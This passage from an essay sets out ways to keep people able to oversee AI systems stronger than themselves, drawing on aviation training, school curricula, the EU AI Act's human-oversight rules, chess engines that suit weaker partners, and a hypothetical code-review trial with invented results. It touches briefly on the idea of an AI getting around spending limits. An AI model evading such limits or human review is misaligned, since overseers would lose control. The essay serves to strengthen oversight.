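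Suppose she disagrees with the AI 40 times in six months. She turns out to be right in 6 of the 30 disagreements about deductions and 8 of the 10 about foreign income. Overruling the AI helps only if she is right more than half the time, so she should usually give way on deductions and hold her ground on foreign income. (She would want more cases before relying on this, because a tossed coin comes up heads at least 8 times in 10 about once in 18 tries.)

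Each entry takes a few minutes. The habit assumes that she will still be right about some things the AI gets wrong. If that stops being true, the record should at least show her that it's time to stop overruling the AI. The evidence that this kind of feedback improves teamwork is only suggestive. Berger and colleagues also point out that feedback has to be accurate and prompt, and that people need some visible sign of when the AI is likely to be wrong. Tax returns meet these conditions fairly well, unlike hiring decisions.

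The accountant should also prepare some returns without AI, so that she can still check the ones AI prepares. Airlines have dealt with a similar problem for decades.

### What airlines do about autopilots

Autopilots do most of the flying on airliners, and pilots have to take over when the autopilot can't handle a situation. On Air France flight 447 in 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots then stalled the plane, which could still fly, and all 228 people aboard died.

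US airline pilots must make at least three take-offs and landings every 90 days. Since 2019, airlines have also had to train them in a simulator to fly by hand at low speed, to manage without reliable speed readings and to recover from a full stall. The Federal Aviation Administration encourages hand flying on ordinary flights but doesn't set a minimum.

Some evidence suggests that recent practice matters. For *Flying the Needles* (2016), Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann had 126 airline pilots fly an approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who land only a few times a month, flew less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying experience. But the pilots weren't randomly assigned to their routes, so other differences between the groups could have contributed.

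It is harder to show that the rules have prevented crashes, because aircraft and air traffic control improved over the same years. In 2016, the US Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA wasn't in a good position to know how often pilots flew by hand.

Pilots may need more practice at diagnosing failures than at flying by hand. The pilots in Casner's study kept most of their manual skills but got worse at working out what had failed. For the accountant, this suggests that unaided sessions should include finding out why a set of accounts doesn't balance, as well as filling in forms.

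Airlines also train crews to challenge one another. In 1978, a United Airlines captain circled near Portland, Oregon, while he dealt with a landing-gear problem. Other crew members knew that fuel was running low but didn't warn him forcefully enough. The plane ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people. The training that grew out of such accidents, crew resource management, teaches junior crew to speak up and captains to listen. People working with a stronger AI could be in the same position as that junior crew, who had less experience than the captain but knew what mattered most.

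The evidence for this training is weaker than its reputation suggests. In 2006, Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 28 evaluations and found that trainees generally liked the courses, but results for learning and behaviour were mixed. There was too little evidence to tell whether the courses made flying safer.

The most useful practice to copy may come from airlines, where a pilot qualified on one type of aircraft has to train again before flying another. Boeing persuaded regulators that pilots of older 737s needed only a short computer-based course for the 737 MAX, and left a new automatic system out of the pilots' manual. That system contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people, after which the FAA required simulator training. AI developers change their models far more often than Boeing changes its aircraft, and people who use AI at work usually switch to the new model without retraining.

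Airlines can afford all this partly because their competitors have to pay for it too. An accounting firm that gives its staff time to work unaided may lose business to one that doesn't. Aviation's approach also depends on pilots being able to fly the plane without the autopilot, so it offers much less guidance about an AI whose work nobody could do unaided.

### Schools

In June 2026, the OECD and European Union published *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (2026), a common guide to teaching about AI in schools. It sets out 19 competences for primary and secondary pupils, each at three levels. In a launch post, Rowe (2026) reports that more than 2,000 people from over 100 countries commented on the draft. Teachers can fit the activities into existing subjects, and some need no AI tools, so using the guide mainly takes teachers' time.

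Much of the framework is about understanding AI, including its energy use, its biases and its effects on copyright. This is useful, but a pupil could learn all of it without getting better at working with AI. In a few competences that come closer to collaboration, pupils learn to decide whether to accept, revise or reject an AI's output, and to set checkpoints for comparing a project's results with their goals.

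In the best activity for this purpose, teams make two timed versions of the same product, one with AI and one without. They decide beforehand which steps to give the AI, then compare the results and change how they divide the work. The comparison is a small measurement of augmentation, or how much AI improves the team's work. If the teacher added a third version made by the AI alone, pupils could also see whether their own contribution had improved the result.

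The framework assumes that judgement, creativity and relationships will remain human strengths, and Rowe writes that AI systems can't replace human judgement. A 12-year-old who learns this in 2026 will probably start work in the 2030s, when it may no longer be a good guide to which tasks to keep. The habit of comparing versions and dividing the work again should last longer. But a consultation, unlike a trial, can't show whether pupils taught this way will work better with AI.

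The Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), the OECD's test of 15-year-olds, could provide some of that evidence. The 2029 test will cover media and AI literacy, and ACER, the Australian organisation running it, expects more than 90 countries and economies to take part. According to Media and Learning's *PISA 2029 to assess students’ Media and AI Literacy*, students will work in simulated online environments that include generative AI tools.

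Vargas-Madriz, Piacentini and colleagues (2026) present the first draft of the test's framework in *Navigating an Evolving Digital World*. They recommend spending a quarter of the time on analysing and evaluating content and another quarter on creating it. Three other competences would share the rest. One of them, "Participate and Collaborate", mainly means working with other people online while understanding how AI affects those interactions. In the example task, students investigate a news story by searching for other sources. This tests an important part of checking AI's work, but not whether a student and an AI do better together than either would alone.

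PISA could measure this by also testing the students and the AI separately. But the test developers have to choose the tasks well before 2029. If time horizons double every four to seven months, they will be about 20 to 180 times as long in spring 2029 as in autumn 2026. Students' results may therefore reflect how well they check information more than how well they work with the AI of 2029.

### Employers and the EU's AI Act

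Many employers provide little training of any kind. In *How to close the gap*, Prising (2026) reports that more than half of workers in a ManpowerGroup survey had received no recent training or mentorship. He runs ManpowerGroup, a staffing company with a commercial interest in the subject.

Article 4 of the EU's AI Act originally required companies that provide or use AI to do their best to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) weakened this rule. Companies now have to take measures to support the development of AI literacy, taking account of people's experience and what they use AI for, but they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The stated reason is that the old rule was a burden, particularly for smaller companies. The European Commission had proposed removing companies' direct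 obligation altogether, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

A company could probably meet the new requirement with a short course that familiarizes staff with what AI is and where it goes wrong. But the Commission also has to publish practical examples of how to comply, and it could include exercises in which staff judge AI's work and then see the right answers. These exercises would cost more than a video, but they would give employers some idea of whether the training had worked.

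Article 14, on human oversight, is more demanding. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can monitor them, interpret their output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The design must also help people stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Another article requires employers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

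The Omnibus delays Article 14's application without changing its wording. According to Cuatrecasas, the article will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas such as hiring and education, and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products. The Commission may also limit Article 14 and other requirements for some of those products if existing safety law gives equivalent protection.

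Even after these dates, Article 14 won't cover many people who check AI's work. A system that screens job applicants counts as high-risk, but one that drafts ordinary business software generally doesn't. Neither article requires employers to measure how many mistakes their overseers catch, so a company could train someone and give her the power to stop a system without knowing whether she would recognise when to stop it.

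### AI that allows for a weaker partner

Developers can make an AI's mistakes easier to find by having it mark the parts of its work it is unsure of, as model Y did for the accountants. They can have it teach, for example by giving hints instead of solutions, as in the trial with maths students. They can also have it choose a solution that its partner can carry out.

In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024), Karim Hamade and colleagues tested this in two kinds of team chess. In one, a random draw before each move decided whether the strong or the weak partner played it. In the other, called hand and brain, the strong partner named a type of piece and the weak partner chose a move with a piece of that type.

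Suppose the strong partner in hand and brain can name the knight or the rook. The best knight move gives the team a 70% chance of winning, but the weak partner finds it 30% of the time and otherwise plays a knight move that gives 40%. Naming the knight therefore gives a 49% chance on average. The best rook move gives 60%, but the weak partner finds it 90% of the time and otherwise plays a rook move that gives 50%. Naming the rook gives 59% on average, so the strong partner should name the rook.

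Hamade's team built chess engines that, unlike ordinary ones, took into account what a weaker partner was likely to do. Teams with these engines beat teams led by a strong engine modelled on AlphaZero, even though the new engines were weaker at ordinary chess. So being a good partner is measurably different from being a good player, and developers can train engines to be better partners with some loss of playing strength.

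The weaker partners in these experiments were programs, mostly ones that imitate human players, so the result needs testing with people. The rules also required the strong partner to share the moves. Outside such games, a company could often do better by letting the strong AI do everything. Building an AI that adapts to weaker partners therefore makes the most sense where people will stay involved anyway, either because the law requires it or because they know something the AI doesn't.

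### Rehearsals with stronger systems

People could also practise supervising AI systems that are already better than they are. Sandwiching experiments do this to test oversight methods, but developers and universities could also use it to train supervisors. A mathematics student could read an AI's proof, decide whether to accept it, and then check her decision with a proof checker, a program that tests every logical step. Her teachers could start with an AI slightly better than she is, move on to stronger ones, and record when her judgement stops being useful. This would roughly measure how large a gap she can handle.

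Proof checkers will still work when AI is better than every mathematician, but most fields have nothing like them. In those fields, experts have to supply the right answers while they still can, so it makes sense to begin soon, even though it takes up their time. If tax specialists mark 1,000 AI-prepared returns now, trainees could still learn from those returns after AI has overtaken the specialists. The mistakes would be an older AI's, though, so it is worth marking new returns for as long as the specialists can do so reliably.

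### A year's programme for code reviewers

A hypothetical software company has 60 developers who review AI-written code with help from a separate AI reviewer. The company randomly chooses 30 of them for a year of training, while the other 30 carry on as usual.

Each week, the trained group spends an hour reviewing six practice code changes. Some contain planted errors, copied from errors that the company's AI made and someone found later. The others are sound. As soon as a developer approves or rejects a change, she sees whether she was right and whether the AI reviewer was. The planted errors exist only in copies of the code, so none can reach customers.

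Planting errors helps because people are bad at finding things they rarely see. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people doing an artificial baggage-screening task missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one in 100 did. In a later study, short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback helped people keep finding targets once the targets became rare again. Many airports already insert pictures of fake weapons into scans of real bags.

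The trained group also writes and debugs code without AI one morning a month. The first and last sessions use equally difficult problems, so the company can see whether people's own ability has changed.

At the end of the year, the company gets a new model that none of the reviewers has used. It has both the old and the new model redo past projects, for which it already has thorough tests, and keeps a mixture of faulty and sound attempts. All 60 reviewers judge 40 attempts by each model, half of them faulty. The results might look like this:

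| Correct decisions (invented) | Old model's code | New model's code |
|---|---|---|
| AI reviewer alone | 78% | 80% |
| Untrained reviewers with AI | 75% | 77% |
| Trained reviewers with AI | 85% | 84% |

The skill has carried over if the trained reviewers do better than the untrained ones on the new model's code. Here, training raises scores by 10 points on the old model's code and 7 on the new model's, so 70% of the benefit has carried over. The trained reviewers also beat the AI reviewer by 4 points, so the company still gains from having them decide. If they had scored 79% on the new code, only 20% of the benefit would have carried over, and the AI reviewer would have made better decisions by itself.

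The company should also measure reviewers' accuracy on faulty and sound changes separately. Suppose the untrained reviewers catch 66% of the new model's faulty changes and wrongly reject 12% of its sound ones, which gives the 77% in the table. If training raised those figures to 78% and 24%, overall accuracy would still be 77%. The reviewers would have become more suspicious without getting better at telling faulty changes from sound ones. This could easily happen, because Wolfe's team found that showing people targets frequently mostly changed how willing they were to report one.

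The programme would take each trained reviewer about 107 hours, or 6% of a working year, if each test decision takes ten minutes. The company would also have to pay someone to prepare the exercises. With 30 people in each group, the company could probably tell whether a 7-point benefit was real, but not whether half of the skill or nearly all of it had survived. Several companies could pool results from the same programme, but they would still have tested only one change of model, and a bigger jump in ability might leave less of the skill intact.

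### Training people or limiting AI

Training could do harm if it makes a company overconfident. Suppose it raises the share of faulty changes that reviewers catch from 66% to 78%, without making them reject more sound ones. Of every 100 faulty changes, 22 then get through instead of 34. But if managers are reassured enough to double the amount of AI-written code, at the same fault rate, 44 get through, which is more than the 34 before training.

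Ben Green makes a similar objection to laws in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't provide the required oversight, so the policies make flawed systems look acceptable. He would require agencies to show that their form of oversight works before they rely on it. The reviewers' test is the sort of evidence he wants, provided the company publishes the share of errors the reviewers miss.

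Practice may also prepare people for the wrong systems. A reviewer who has spent a year judging single changes might be little help with an AI that rewrites a whole program over a weekend. The company would find this out at the next retest and could drop whatever hadn't carried over, but it would already have spent the time. If developers slowed down, each year of practice would stay useful for longer.

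The main alternative to training is to limit what AI may decide. If a company lets an AI pay invoices of up to €500, and no more than 20 a day, the AI can't lose more than €10,000 in a day even if nobody notices a mistake. Training can't guarantee that. But the limit only works if the AI can't get around it, and the company loses some of the benefit of a capable AI because people still have to approve larger payments.

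Limits should come first for decisions a company can't undo, because they work from the first day and don't depend on anyone spotting an error. But as AI improves, managers will want to raise the €500 limit, and someone will have to judge whether the AI is reliable enough. People who have practised finding its mistakes, and know how many they miss, would be better prepared to make that judgment.
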